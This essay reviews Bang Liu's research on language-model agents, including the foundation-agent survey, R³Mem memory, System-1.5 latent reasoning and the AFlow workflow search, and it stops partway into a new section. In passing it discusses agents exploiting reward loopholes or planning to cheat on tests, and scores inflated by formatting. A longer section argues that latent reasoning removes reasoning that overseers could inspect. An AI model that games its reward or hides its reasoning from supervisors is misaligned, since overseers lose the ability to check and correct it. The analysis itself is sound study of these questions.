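# Bang Liu's research on language-model agents, reasoning and knowledge

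## What Liu and his co-authors mean by a foundation agent

Bang Liu is an associate professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and an associate member of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a national research award. He works on natural language processing, AI for materials science and health, and increasingly agents, AI systems that carry out a task by acting on their surroundings. He received his first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2013 and his doctorate from the University of Alberta in 2020, the year he joined Montréal. The news list on his homepage, *Bang Liu*, shows roughly when his focus changed. In 2022 his papers were about completing taxonomies, reasoning over graphs and tagging social media posts, and he taught a course on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Papers on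 multi-agent reasoning and agent learning appear in 2024. By January 2025 he also had papers on an agent that operates graphical interfaces and on the automated design of workflows, programs that link several model calls and tools. Mila's profile, *Bang Liu*, still lists data mining and learning on graphs among his topics, but not agents.

In March 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues released *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, a survey of the whole area. It uses "foundation agent" to mean an autonomous system that keeps learning, maintains structured internal states and pursues long-term goals. It covers the single agent, the ways agents improve themselves, societies of agents, and safety. The first version ran to 264 pages; the current one, from August 2025, has 48 authors. RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2025), a magazine serial adapted from the survey, uses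 later wording than the first version, and some of the changes are substantive.

### Engines and vehicles

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It can write a dinner recipe on request, but it does not check the fridge, order the missing onions or remember next month that the guests disliked the dish. An agent repeatedly observes an environment, decides what to do and acts on it. The best-known textbook definition, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives through sensors and acts through actuators, including a thermostat.

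Liu and colleagues compare an LLM to an engine, and agents to the cars, boats and aeroplanes that people build with engines. An engine goes nowhere by itself, and the RealKM instalment on this point lists the parts an LLM is missing: perception beyond text, action, memory that outlasts the text a model can take in at once, a world model (an internal representation of how the environment changes), motivation, and learning. Each part brings its own problems. A memory store needs a rule for what to keep and a way to find it again. An agent that updates its own model while working may lose old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. An inaccurate world model misleads the agent, and long simulations take time.

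The analogy is useful, but how much the vehicle builder has to add to the engine changes over time. Developers have trained the model itself to perform several functions that the analogy would assign to the rest of the vehicle. Liu and colleagues themselves describe LLMs that call outside software through a built-in interface, and "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which their developers train to work through a problem in many steps.

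### The agent loop

In the framework, time runs in discrete steps t. At each step, the environment has a state sₜ and the agent has a mental state Mₜ, which is everything the agent carries from one step to the next. Liu and his co-authors divide the mental state into memory, world model, emotion, goals and reward signals, and they leave the list open.

| Stage | Formula | What happens |
|---|---|---|
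| Perception | oₜ = P(sₜ, Mₜ₋₁) | The agent draws an observation from the environment, and its previous mental state steers its attention |
| Learning | Mₜ = L(Mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) | It revises its mental state in the light of its last action and the new observation |
| Reasoning | aₜ = R(Mₜ) | It chooses an action |
| Execution | a′ₜ = E(aₜ) | It converts the choice into a form that has an effect outside |
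| Transition | sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, a′ₜ) | The environment changes |

For example, an agent might be asked to move a dental appointment to next week. Its environment is the clinic's booking page, which shows two free slots, Tuesday at nine and Thursday at four, and an advertisement for tooth whitening. The agent's mental state includes a memory that its user works mornings, a world model in which free slots disappear as other patients take them, the goal of a new appointment, and a reward signal that counts a completed booking as good and a double booking as bad. This mental state steers perception, so the agent's observation includes the two slots but not the advertisement. Learning adds the slots to memory and marks Tuesday as a clash. Reasoning then selects Thursday, and execution turns that choice into a click at a particular point on the screen. The clinic's system removes the slot and sends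 a confirmation, which the agent will read at the next step.

For the emotion component, Liu and colleagues have in mind internal signals that shift an agent's priorities, not conscious feelings. A booking agent, for example, might have a level of urgency that rises when only two slots remain.

An action can be purely internal, such as planning or decision-making. The agent could therefore have spent the whole step drafting a plan to book the new slot and then cancel the old one, without clicking anything. The formulas allow this because learning takes the previous action as an input, so a plan from one step enters the mental state at the next.

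P, L, R and E are placeholders that would fit a chess program or a person about as well as an LLM. The later wording in RealKM replaces L with a single objective that balances fidelity to experience, economy of internal representation, and foresight over several time horizons. RealKM presents supervised learning, reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and four other families of methods as cases of this objective. Because the objective covers every established method, it helps in comparing ways of learning but rules none of them out, so an engineer who wants to build an agent still has to choose one.

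### The definition, and three systems to try it on

The loop describes agents in general, and a foundation agent has to meet a higher standard. By the definition of Liu and colleagues it actively perceives varied signals, learns continuously from experience so as to refine its internal states, and reasons about external and internal actions on the way to complex, long-term objectives. They attach five capabilities:

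1. active perception across several kinds of input, such as text, images and physical sensing;
2. continual revision of its own mental state;
3. reasoning and planning toward goals on its own initiative;
4. purposeful action, which includes internal action such as self-reflection;
5. the ability to work in teams or societies of agents.

They also name three pillars that distinguish such a system. Sustained autonomy means the agent works toward long-term goals without step-by-step human intervention. Adaptive learning means its internal representations keep evolving over diverse experiences. Purposeful reasoning means the agent acts according to goals and values that it maintains itself.

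A plain chatbot doesn't qualify as a foundation agent because it waits for the user, keeps no goal after the conversation ends, and doesn't change its behavior based on earlier conversations. Adding a saved file of user preferences brings it slightly closer to meeting the learning requirement but doesn't make it more autonomous.

A fixed workflow is a less obvious case. Consider a program that reads invoices with an LLM, checks the totals with a second call and pays the supplier. It acts in the world, with real money, and may run for months without anyone stepping in. But a programmer decided the order of the steps, and the goal exists in the programmer's head and in the code. If the supplier changes its invoice format, the workflow makes the same mistake every day until someone repairs it. So it runs unattended without having autonomy in the survey's sense, and it has neither of the other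 two pillars. (Liu and others have also built software that searches for better workflows; there the adapting happens in the search, outside the workflow.)

The definition is hard to apply to coding agents. Such an agent receives a bug report, reads the relevant files, forms a plan, edits the code, runs the tests and revises its work when they fail. Within the task it shows autonomy and purposeful reasoning, though a user supplied the goal. Learning is harder to judge. The loop's formula counts any update of the mental state as learning, so an agent that notes a failed test has learned something. The definition itself requires more than this, namely continual adaptation over diverse experiences. As RealKM notes, live updates risk drift from the version that developers tested, so production systems often confine change to side modules and keep the core model fixed. A coding agent that writes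 lessons into a notes file and reads them in the next project arguably meets the definition's requirement, but one that keeps nothing between sessions does not.

Liu and colleagues give no threshold for any part of this definition, such as how long "sustained" is or how much improvement counts as "adaptive". It is also unclear whether emotion is required. The definition's first sentence gives emotional states as one example of an internal state, but the second capability lists them among the things the agent maintains. On the strict reading, hardly any working product would be a foundation agent, which suggests that the definition is best taken as a research goal.

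Other researchers use the term more broadly. Xiaoqian Liu and three co-authors, a separate group, had already used it in *Position* (2024) for general-purpose decision-making models with a unified representation of many environments and tasks. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) cites Bang Liu's survey but includes semi-autonomous systems, as long as a foundation model makes the decisions and is supported by mechanisms for memory and action. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) requires only that an LLM form the core of an autonomous loop that perceives, reasons, acts and revises its behaviour over long periods. Today's coding agents easily meet both 2026 definitions. In a recent paper, "foundation agent" does not necessarily mean a system with the five capabilities.

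### Where the reward sits

Liu and his co-authors present their loop as a generalisation of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an older model in which the agent cannot see the true state of the environment. The agent receives observations and keeps a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the environment might be in. A designer fixes a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

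Liu and colleagues list four differences between their agent framework and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Their transition function need not be probabilistic. Reward is part of the agent's mental state and may change along with its goals, emotions and world model. The agent may follow habits or social cues instead of maximising expected reward. They also use separate named modules for the information that a POMDP keeps in one belief state.

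The first difference is slight, since a deterministic transition is a probabilistic one in which a single outcome has probability one. The fourth is a choice of engineering and exposition. It may make an agent easier to inspect, but it gives the agent no information that a full belief state would lack. The second difference is the substantial one. A reward outside the agent provides a fixed standard for comparing policies. Once the reward can evolve with the agent's own goals, the formalism no longer contains a fixed standard for telling improvement from drift, so somebody has to supply one from outside. In return, the framework can describe an agent that revises its own aims, as people do, which a fixed r(s, a) does not allow.

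That freedom carries a risk, and Liu and his co-authors seem to have become more aware of it. According to RealKM, they argue that an agent may need internally generated goals to be truly autonomous, but warn, citing Mila founder Yoshua Bengio, that giving AI intrinsic motivation is potentially dangerous. Bengio goes further. Tur (2025), in *Remarks from IVADO's First Workshop on Improving the Capabilities and Safety of Agents*, reports that he told a Montréal audience in October 2025 that researchers should build systems that model the world and have no goals at all. People who build agents still use the older formalism daily. At the same workshop, Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University presented work on web agents that models their interactions with web pages as POMDPs, because this makes search more effective.

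### The map of brain functions

Behind the modules stands a comparison with the brain. The authors complain that current agents are ad hoc assemblies, with memory or planning bolted on piecemeal, whereas the brain achieves general intelligence by integrating specialised parts. They go through the brain region by region and grade how far AI research has come with each function. In the first version the grades include these:

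| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Well developed | Visual perception, language, hearing, simple reflexes |
| L2 | Partial progress | Planning, decision-making, logical reasoning, working memory, attention, motor coordination |
| L3 | Rarely explored | Self-awareness, inhibitory control, empathy, motivational drives, touch |

Episodic memory (memory of particular events) and lifelong learning were at L2 in March 2025 and are at L3 in the later text. The later account of the map also adds the caution that most abilities arise from networks across several regions, so a label's position on the drawing means little.

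The change of grade exposes a weakness in the scale, which mixes how much researchers have worked on a function with how well the results perform. Lifelong learning remains unsolved, but "underexplored" is the wrong word for it, because researchers have studied catastrophic forgetting for years. Liu and his co-authors cite a method from 2017 and a review from 2019. Autonomic regulation has the opposite problem. Few people work on it because, as they concede, a program without a body has no heartbeat to regulate.

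Liu and colleagues say that biology serves them as "inspiration rather than direct replication", and that neural networks, symbolic logic or a hybrid could implement any of the modules. This protects them from the charge of bad neuroscience, but it also means that no finding about the hippocampus could show their memory module to be wrong. The agent loop would still run without the anatomy. Neuroscience influences the mathematics in one place, where the previous mental state is an input to perception. They connect this with György Buzsáki's view that brains actively construct what they perceive. Otherwise, the brain serves as a checklist that draws attention to faculties an engineer starting from an LLM might never think of. Inhibitory control is a good example, since an agent that exploits a loophole in its reward has failed to hold back.

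Other checklists are possible. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* starts from a similar complaint, that agent engineering has useful parts but no science, and draws on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication. It examines how to get reliable goal-directed behaviour out of unreliable components. That may be a more practical starting point for someone whose agent fails hundreds of steps into a task.

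### How the judgements of 2025 have aged

Later work is relevant to two of the survey's judgments about LLMs, one on planning and one on creativity. In March 2025 Liu and colleagues wrote that LLMs could help with a travel plan but could not yet produce fully complex plans for professional tasks, because they match patterns where causal understanding is needed and rely on training data that does not change. They described LLMs' creativity as "statistical creativity", a recombination of training data "lacking depth, originality, and emotional resonance".

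The verdict on planning held for some months. At the Montréal workshop in October 2025, according to Tur, Salakhutdinov still saw agents struggle with long-term planning and abstraction. By May 2026 this had changed. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes agents that work through thousands of reasoning steps toward complex, open-ended goals, and lists progress in software engineering, computer use, mathematical proof and scientific discovery. One of the survey's two reasons has also weakened. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* reports a growing line of work on agents that improve from their own experience after deployment, so they no longer depend on training data alone.

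It is therefore no longer fair to say that agents cannot plan. But a long run is weak evidence of a good plan, since an agent may need a thousand steps because its first plan was bad. Both 2026 papers also treat dependable agents as a goal not yet reached.

"Statistical creativity" is harder to test because the phrase does not specify what would count as evidence against it. If an agent found a new mathematical proof, one could call the proof a recombination of known techniques. But that would also describe most human proofs, so the phrase would no longer distinguish people from machines.

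The authors have somewhat softened their claim about creativity. The later wording, which RealKM carries, no longer lists "depth" and plain "originality" among the things LLMs lack. The list is now emotional grounding, lived experience and "intentional originality". No theorem can refute the revised claim, because it concerns how a work comes about rather than its quality.

### How much of this is Liu's own view

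Liu is the first author and one of five corresponding authors, with Jian Pei, Qiang Yang, Xiaoliang Qi and Chenglin Wu. The title page also lists him and more than a dozen others as major contributors, but it does not show who wrote which chapters. The text is uneven, as one would expect with so many authors. The pages on planning criticize LLMs for lacking a built-in mechanism for slow, deliberate reasoning, two pages after an admiring account of models trained to do exactly that. Neither passage can safely be attributed to Liu.

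Yu Su of Ohio State University, one of Liu's co-authors, gave his own view at the October 2025 workshop. According to Tur, he argued that agents had become relatively strong at using computers but remained weak in symbolic reasoning.

There is little from 2025 that records Liu's views separately from his co-authors'. In early March he gave a keynote under the survey's title at SANER 2025, a software engineering conference in Montréal, some weeks before the survey came out. In the abstract he proposes to look at agents through a "modular and cognitive science-inspired lens" and then follows the book's four parts in order. The keynote is good evidence that he holds the framework as his own position, but it doesn't show who first thought of it. He also gave tutorials at a boot camp at Duke University in May and at a summer school on deep learning for science at Berkeley in June. His keynote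 biography lists "theory and techniques for AGI" (artificial general intelligence) among his interests, with intelligent agents as an example. He therefore sees agents as part of the path to general-purpose AI, but the biography doesn't commit him to a date or to the view that a complete set of brain-like modules would be enough.

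## Knowledge, memory and reasoning

Suppose a medical agent has a stored note that a patient is allergic to penicillin. The note is memory because the agent keeps it and can retrieve it. If the agent also correctly predicts that amoxicillin would harm this patient, it has knowledge about the world. Reasoning takes the agent from its current state to a decision, such as questioning a prescription. A mistaken note would still be memory, but not knowledge. A model can also have knowledge without a note, for example if it learned in training that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

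Liu's early work put knowledge into graphs that people can read. As a doctoral student, he helped build Story Forest, a system at the Chinese internet company Tencent that sorts breaking news into events and links the events into stories. In *Growing Story Forest Online from Massive Breaking News* (2018; journal version 2020), a two-layer clustering method groups articles about the same event, and a second algorithm adds new events to story trees as each day's news arrives. On 60 gigabytes of Chinese news, 83% of Story Forest's links between events were logically correct, compared with 33% for more complex story graphs. An editor can check any of these links by reading the two events it joins, but can't check the memory and reasoning methods that Liu's group published in 2025 this way.

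### Knowledge as prediction

In the survey's chapter on scientific discovery, Liu and colleagues measure an agent's intelligence by how well it predicts what it has not yet observed. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the world's true distribution P and the agent's predicted distribution Q:

D = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is zero when the prediction matches the truth and grows as the difference between them increases. If an agent gives heads a probability of 0.9 when the coin is fair, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. If the agent revises its estimate to 0.6, the divergence drops to about 0.02. The chance of mistaking the real coin for the one the agent imagines shrinks roughly as e^(−ND) over N tosses, where D is the divergence. After ten tosses, that factor is about 0.006 for the original estimate and 0.8 for the revised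 one, so they would usually reveal the first error but not the second.

Liu and his co-authors give an example from chemistry in which two agents predict whether a certain iron phosphate can be made. The compound exists as a natural mineral, so the true probability is 1. One agent guesses at random and has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. The other agent calculates that the compound is more stable than its competitors and leans towards yes. If it settled on 0.9, its divergence would be about 0.11.

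The measure scores an agent by the negative of its divergence over everything still unknown, given what it has stored in memory, so a perfect score is zero. When the agent has little relevant memory, the score depends on its world model, which Liu and colleagues liken to fluid intelligence. As memory fills, the score reflects what psychologists call crystallised intelligence.

They then prove that, on average, the score never falls as the agent gathers observations. The proof is sound, but part of the gain arises only because the agent has fewer observations left to predict. Suppose the biased agent has to predict two tosses of the fair coin, with a total divergence of 1.02. It watches the first toss and learns nothing, so it still gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the second. Its divergence is now 0.51, because only one toss remains. By this measure the agent has become more intelligent,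 although its idea of the coin is as wrong as before. The expected gain from an observation equals the divergence on the thing observed, so a badly mistaken agent gains more from it than a well-informed one. Liu and his co-authors draw a more attractive lesson from the same equation, that a scientific agent should seek observations it expects to find surprising.

Nobody can compute the full measure for a real agent. It requires the true distribution of everything the agent has not yet observed, which is what researchers are trying to find out. It also requires the agent's probability for every outcome, and the divergence becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to even one event that does occur. The chapter's curves of growing intelligence are schematic, not measurements.

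Comparing two agents is more practical. The divergence equals the agent's average log loss (the penalty for giving low probability to what happens) minus the entropy of the world, which is the same for every agent. An evaluator can therefore estimate the difference in divergence without knowing P, by testing both agents on the same unseen data and subtracting one average loss from the other. This works only if both agents face the same questions with the same information, and the result applies only to the chosen data. An error about a drug dose also gets the same weight as an equally improbable error about trivia.

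### Storing and recovering

The survey divides an agent's memory process into retention and retrieval. In retention, the agent acquires and filters information, encodes what remains for storage, and derives something more useful from it by reflecting, summarising or selectively forgetting. In retrieval, it matches stored items to the present situation or draws on memories in a network's weights. It then uses the result, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds retrieved documents to the text an LLM reads before answering. Even with the right document, the model may not stay faithful to it, a problem that the group's CARE method addresses.

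A language model's memory can be kept in an external store, such as a database of past conversations, but the store keeps growing. Memory in the network's weights is compact, but the model may fail to recall it or may invent something instead. In *R³Mem*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the memory in the network and tried to make recall reliable. Liu is the corresponding author of this four-author paper.

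Wang and colleagues first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, break 2,178 documents into paragraphs, sentences and key entities such as people and places. The documents averaged about 7,500 tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. R³Mem learns to produce a paragraph from a document, a sentence from a paragraph and an entity from a sentence. It splits text that is too long to handle at once into segments. Eight trainable vectors, called virtual memory tokens, summarise each segment and carry the summary into the next.

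The network underneath is LLaMA 3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Its original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts the memory tokens and some small added modules. These modules make each layer reversible by splitting its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂:

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)  
y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

If F squares a number, G doubles it, x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 5, then y₁ is 3 + 5² = 28 and y₂ is 5 + 2 × 28 = 61. Subtracting twice 28 from 61 recovers x₂, and subtracting 5² from 28 then recovers x₁. The layer can be reversed even though squaring alone cannot, since 5 and −5 have the same square.

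Reversibility saves hardware memory because the computer can reconstruct intermediate values during training instead of storing them. A training run took about 13 hours on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. Reversibility also lets one network compress text when run forwards and expand it when run backwards. Training penalises errors in compression, errors in expansion and, at half weight, failures to recover the original after a round trip.

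Wang and colleagues compare this to zipping and unzipping a file, but the comparison overstates how much can be recovered. A reversible layer returns its exact input only when it has its complete output, and a short summary is not the complete output. Many documents could reduce to the same name, so the backward pass generates a probable original. Any detail missing from the summary has to come from what the added modules learned in training.

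The first test measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, where lower is better. The main baselines were RMT, MELODI and MemoRAG, other models with built-in memory.

| Model | Web pages (C4) | Books (PG19) | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary fine-tuning | 19.04 | 8.10 | 4.31 |
| RMT | 17.67 | 7.04 | 3.56 |
| MELODI | 15.25 | 6.21 | – |
| MemoRAG | 15.37 | 5.92 | 3.35 |
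| R³Mem, document-to-paragraph pairs only | 17.16 | 7.15 | 3.69 |
| R³Mem, no backward training | 15.83 | 6.41 | 3.21 |
| R³Mem | 13.38 | 5.21 | 2.39 |

R³Mem had the lowest perplexity on all three collections. On web pages, its advantage over the fine-tuned base model is about 0.35 nats per token, a small but measurable part of the survey's divergence. Without backward training, it falls behind MemoRAG on books and web pages, so training in both directions matters. But its perplexity rises more when it is trained on only the document-to-paragraph pairs, so GPT-4o's preparation of the data seems at least as important as the reversible design. The margins may also overstate R³Mem's advantage, because Wang and colleagues report the best of its four runs and took MELODI's figures from its own paper, as MELODI's code was not public.

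Next, Wang and colleagues asked questions without supplying the source documents and scored the answers by F1, which measures overlap with a reference answer. On questions that drew on the same body of knowledge as the training documents, R³Mem scored 53, against 38 for the base model. On questions from textbooks in other fields, it scored 36, against 37 for the base model. R³Mem had stored particular material without improving its general knowledge. When they extended training from 2 passes over the data to as many as 32, scores on familiar material kept rising while scores on the unfamiliar subjects fell.

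Wang and colleagues also put R³Mem into SiliconFriend, a companion chatbot, in place of its external memory bank. They used ten days of conversation with 15 simulated users and 194 questions to test the chatbot's memory. R³Mem scored highest overall, mainly because it retrieved the relevant memories more accurately. The coherence of the replies hardly changed. They published the scores in rescaled form, so the practical size of the improvement is unclear.

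In this test the chatbot's old memory bank retrieved a past exchange, which might be irrelevant. R³Mem generated one instead, so it might describe a conversation that never took place. R³Mem also had to be trained on the dialogue history to remember it, so an agent that meets new people every day would need repeated training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that new memories may overwrite old ones or damage the model's general knowledge, and that good training pairs are expensive. Deleting one person's data would also be harder, since there is no single entry to remove.

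Other researchers have since worked on memories that an agent can edit as it works. In some newer systems, the LLM decides when to call tools that store, retrieve, update or discard items. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) surveys stores of linked items, a form close to Liu's earlier work, and distinguishes memory for knowledge from memory for the agent's own experience. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) covers how memories form and evolve as well as how agents retrieve them. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* describes new benchmarks that test whether an agent gets better at its tasks as its memory develops. R³Mem's experiments measured recall from a history it had already trained on, so they don't show how it would do on such a benchmark.

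### Reasoning with fewer words

A few months later the same four authors applied compression to reasoning. An LLM that writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, has to generate every word, including those that contribute little. Asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 12 trays with 8 rolls each and selling 70, the model may restate the problem and write out a plan before it calculates 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 70 = 26. Latent reasoning avoids generating much of this text by passing the model's internal numerical state from one step to the next without turning it into words. But earlier latent methods used the same amount of computation on every step.

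Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *System-1.5 Reasoning*, vary the amount. The name places the method between System 1 and System 2, psychologists' terms for fast intuition and slow deliberation. It uses two shortcuts:

- The depth shortcut saves work within a step. An LLM normally sends each token through a whole stack of layers. Here an unimportant token leaves the stack early through a small side branch, while an important one continues to the deeper layers.
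- The step shortcut saves work between steps. The model reuses its internal state from one step at a later one and skips the trivial steps between them.

In the baker's problem, the multiplication and subtraction should get the full depth, and the restatement should get very little.

The model learns this by self-distillation, in which one version of a model trains another. In the first stage, a version that reasons in words trains one that reasons in latent states. In the second, the latent version, which still takes every step at full depth, trains one that uses shortcuts. The model therefore doesn't have to learn to reason without words and to save computation at the same time.

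The main result is on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Ordinary chain-of-thought training reached 46.94% accuracy and System-1.5 reached 46.66%. The paper's prose reverses these two figures, but they differ by only about four problems in a test set of 1,319. System-1.5 ran inference more than 20 times faster and generated 92.31% fewer tokens. The later conference abstract of *System-1.5 Reasoning* gives the token reduction as 91.0%. If the speed figure and the 92.31% figure come from the same runs, generating about one-thirteenth as many tokens would explain a thirteenfold speedup, and less work per token would explain the remaining factor of about 1.5.

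This is a large saving with almost no loss of accuracy, but the models were very small by current standards. Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and LLaMA 3.2 with one billion, and their results table does not specify which model produced which figures. Larger models solved most of GSM8K years ago. It is also fairly easy to tell important steps from trivial ones in school arithmetic, but when an agent works on a large program, a passing remark about a file name may turn out to explain a failure twenty steps later. The GSM8K result does not show that the shortcuts would preserve such a remark.

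### What people can no longer inspect

A teacher can read a written chain of thought and see that a pupil's software multiplied correctly and then subtracted the wrong number. A developer can search an agent's written reasoning for a plan to cheat on a test. Latent reasoning removes much of this text. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this loss, and their paper has no limitations section.

The loss of written reasoning is smaller than it first appears, because a model can write a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way. Researchers have also trained classifiers that predict from a model's latent states whether its answer will be correct, so those states are not completely opaque. But such a classifier provides only a prediction, with no explanation. A prediction may be enough for school arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer. It is much less useful for an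 agent that moves money or changes a company's software, because a person may need to know the reason for an action before allowing it.

Work on latent reasoning continued in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), in which Zhu, Wang and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, use models that run through the same layers repeatedly. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, which appeared by spring 2026, focuses on how legible latent reasoning models are.

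Other methods mix latent and written reasoning. *SwiReasoning* (2025), which cites System-1.5, switches between the two, and *ThinkRouter* (2026) routes a model's thinking between them. People can still read the written part, but its value for oversight depends on how the model selects what to write. A method designed for speed and accuracy will leave out the steps that matter least to the answer, which may include those a supervisor most wants to see.

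## Building agents and measuring what they can do

Better memory and reasoning improve individual parts of an agent. Its builder must also decide the order in which the parts work, then find out which ones the agent's success depends on. Liu and his collaborators have worked on both problems. In one project, a search program designs the agent's procedure. In others, they examine an agent's parts separately or test it in a new setting.

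### Searching for a workflow

A company that wants an LLM to write short programs might ask it for three versions, pick one, test it, and ask for a repair if the test fails. Engineers usually arrive at such a workflow by trial and error. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2024) automates this process. Liu is twelfth of the 14 authors and not a corresponding author, so the paper is weaker evidence of his own ideas than papers he wrote with one or two others.

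AFlow represents a workflow as Python code. Each call to an LLM has a model, a prompt, a temperature (which controls how random the output is) and an output format. Ordinary code connects the calls, so a workflow can contain loops and conditions. In simplified form, the best workflow AFlow found for MBPP, a set of small programming problems, looks like this:

```
drafts = three programs written by the LLM
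best   = choose(drafts)
result = run_test(best)
if result is a pass: return best
otherwise:           return repair(best, result)
```

The number of possible programs is unlimited, so Zhang and colleagues narrowed the search. They fixed the model, temperature and format, and let AFlow change only the prompts and the connecting code. They also supplied ready-made building blocks called operators, such as Ensemble, which chooses among several answers, and Programmer, which writes and runs Python.

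AFlow explores the possibilities with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs that grows a tree of options and spends more trials on the promising branches. Here each point in the tree is a complete workflow. A fifth of each data set guides the search, and the rest serves for the final test. Each round has four steps:

1. AFlow draws an earlier workflow at random, with better odds for high scorers. The blank starting workflow stays in the draw, so the search can always begin afresh.
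2. An LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes one change to the chosen workflow.
3. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the search problems and averages the scores.
4. It stores the change and the new score with the parent workflow, and marks the change as a success or a failure.

When AFlow returns to a workflow, it shows the LLM which earlier changes to that workflow helped or failed, along with logs of wrong answers. An earlier system, ADAS, put every past workflow into the prompt as one growing list. AFlow stops after 20 rounds, or sooner if its best workflows stop improving.

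### One search by hand

Zhang and colleagues published the log of a search on MATH, a set of competition problems. The starting workflow, a single LLM call, scored 48.7%. In round 2 the LLM added the Programmer operator and a step that tidies the answer, and the score rose to 52.4%. In round 3 it added an ensemble and reached 52.8%. AFlow then had to choose a parent for round 4, using this formula:

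P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp[α(sᵢ − s_max)] / Σⱼ exp[α(sⱼ − s_max)]

Here n is the number of workflows in the draw, sᵢ is a workflow's score and s_max is the best score. With λ = 0.2 and n = 3, the first term gives every workflow 0.067. With α = 0.4 and scores in percentage points, the exponentials are 0.20, 0.87 and 1, which add up to 2.07. The blank workflow's chance is 0.067 + 0.8 × 0.20/2.07, or 14%. The second workflow gets 40% and the third 45%. If the scores were entered as fractions, all three chances would be about 33%. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues swap the values of λ and α, which would give 25%, 37% and 39%.

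In round 5, AFlow went back to the third workflow. The LLM added a call that writes out a detailed solution, and the score rose to 55.1%.

Some of these steps have little evidence behind them. Every score in the log is a multiple of 1/595, which is consistent with 119 problems run five times each. If so, the third workflow beat the second by only two correct answers, 314 to 312. Two other attempts to add an ensemble to the second workflow, described in nearly the same words, scored 52.4% and 47.2%, and AFlow recorded both as failures. A second search could easily have taken a different path.

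### What the search gained

Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow on six benchmarks, using GPT-4o-mini to run the workflows. HotpotQA and DROP test reading, HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and GSM8K and MATH test mathematics.

| Benchmark | Single call | Best manual method | ADAS | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
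| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 50.8 | 35.4 | 56.2 |

AFlow averaged 80.3, and the best single manual method averaged 76.0. The reported gain of 5.7% is relative; the absolute gain is 4.3 points. AFlow led the best manual method by nearly ten points on MBPP, but by less than one on GSM8K. Part of the MBPP margin may come from running code, because AFlow's workflow could run its program on the first test case of each problem, while the manual methods in the comparison only prompt the model.

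Without any operators, AFlow still reached 93.1% on GSM8K and wrote its own version of an ensemble. Zhang and colleagues call this surprising, but their standing instructions to the LLM recommend ensembles by name and explain how they work, which is a strong hint.

According to the abstract, smaller models outperform GPT-4o on specific tasks at 4.55% of its inference cost, but in the detailed figures the run at that cost only ties with GPT-4o, at 93.9% on HumanEval. Runs with DeepSeek-V2.5, at 5.92% of GPT-4o's cost, and GPT-4o-mini, at 8.05%, both score 94.7%, a lead of about one problem in a test set of 131. These costs exclude the search that produced the workflow, so the saving depends on using the workflow many times.

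All these models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. This affects the workflows as well as the scores, since a workflow suits the model it was found with. When GPT-4o-mini ran the workflow AFlow had found using DeepSeek, it scored 90.8% on HumanEval, four points below the workflow found using GPT-4o-mini itself. A later system, *A²Flow* (2025), removes some of the remaining manual work by deriving the operators from examples. Its reported gains over leading baselines are 2.4% on general tasks and 19.3% on embodied ones, while using 37% fewer resources.

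### The limits of automatic scoring

AFlow can improve workflows only for tasks whose results it can score. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare an answer with the key or run a test. Even there, a higher score may reflect better formatting. In round 2 of the MATH search, the LLM wrote a new prompt with an instruction to put the final answer in a box, the format used for scoring. AFlow's best workflow for HotpotQA ends by cutting the answer down to a short phrase. Zhang and colleagues count such formatting as a strength, and it does help a user who wants that format, but it doesn't make the model better at reading or mathematics.

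For tasks without an answer key, they replaced the scoring function with GPT-4o, which gave up to 20 points for relevance, quality, structure and comparison with an ideal answer. They also paid three people to score the results. One task was to write a novel. GPT-4o and the people both ranked the eighth version best and the first worst, but GPT-4o gave the first version 12 points and the people gave it 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked directly, had declined to write the novel, and its reply described the request as being for exactly 20,000 words. GPT-4o gave full marks to the winning workflow, which produced 27,000 words.

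In a second task, proposing research ideas, the judge's average scores for eight versions ranged from 17.6 to 19.7, while the human averages ranged from 9.7 to 19.1. The best and worst versions were again the same in both sets of scores. Such a judge might be adequate for a search that only needs to rank candidates, but someone deciding whether a result is good enough to use could not rely on its scores.

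### Taking an agent apart

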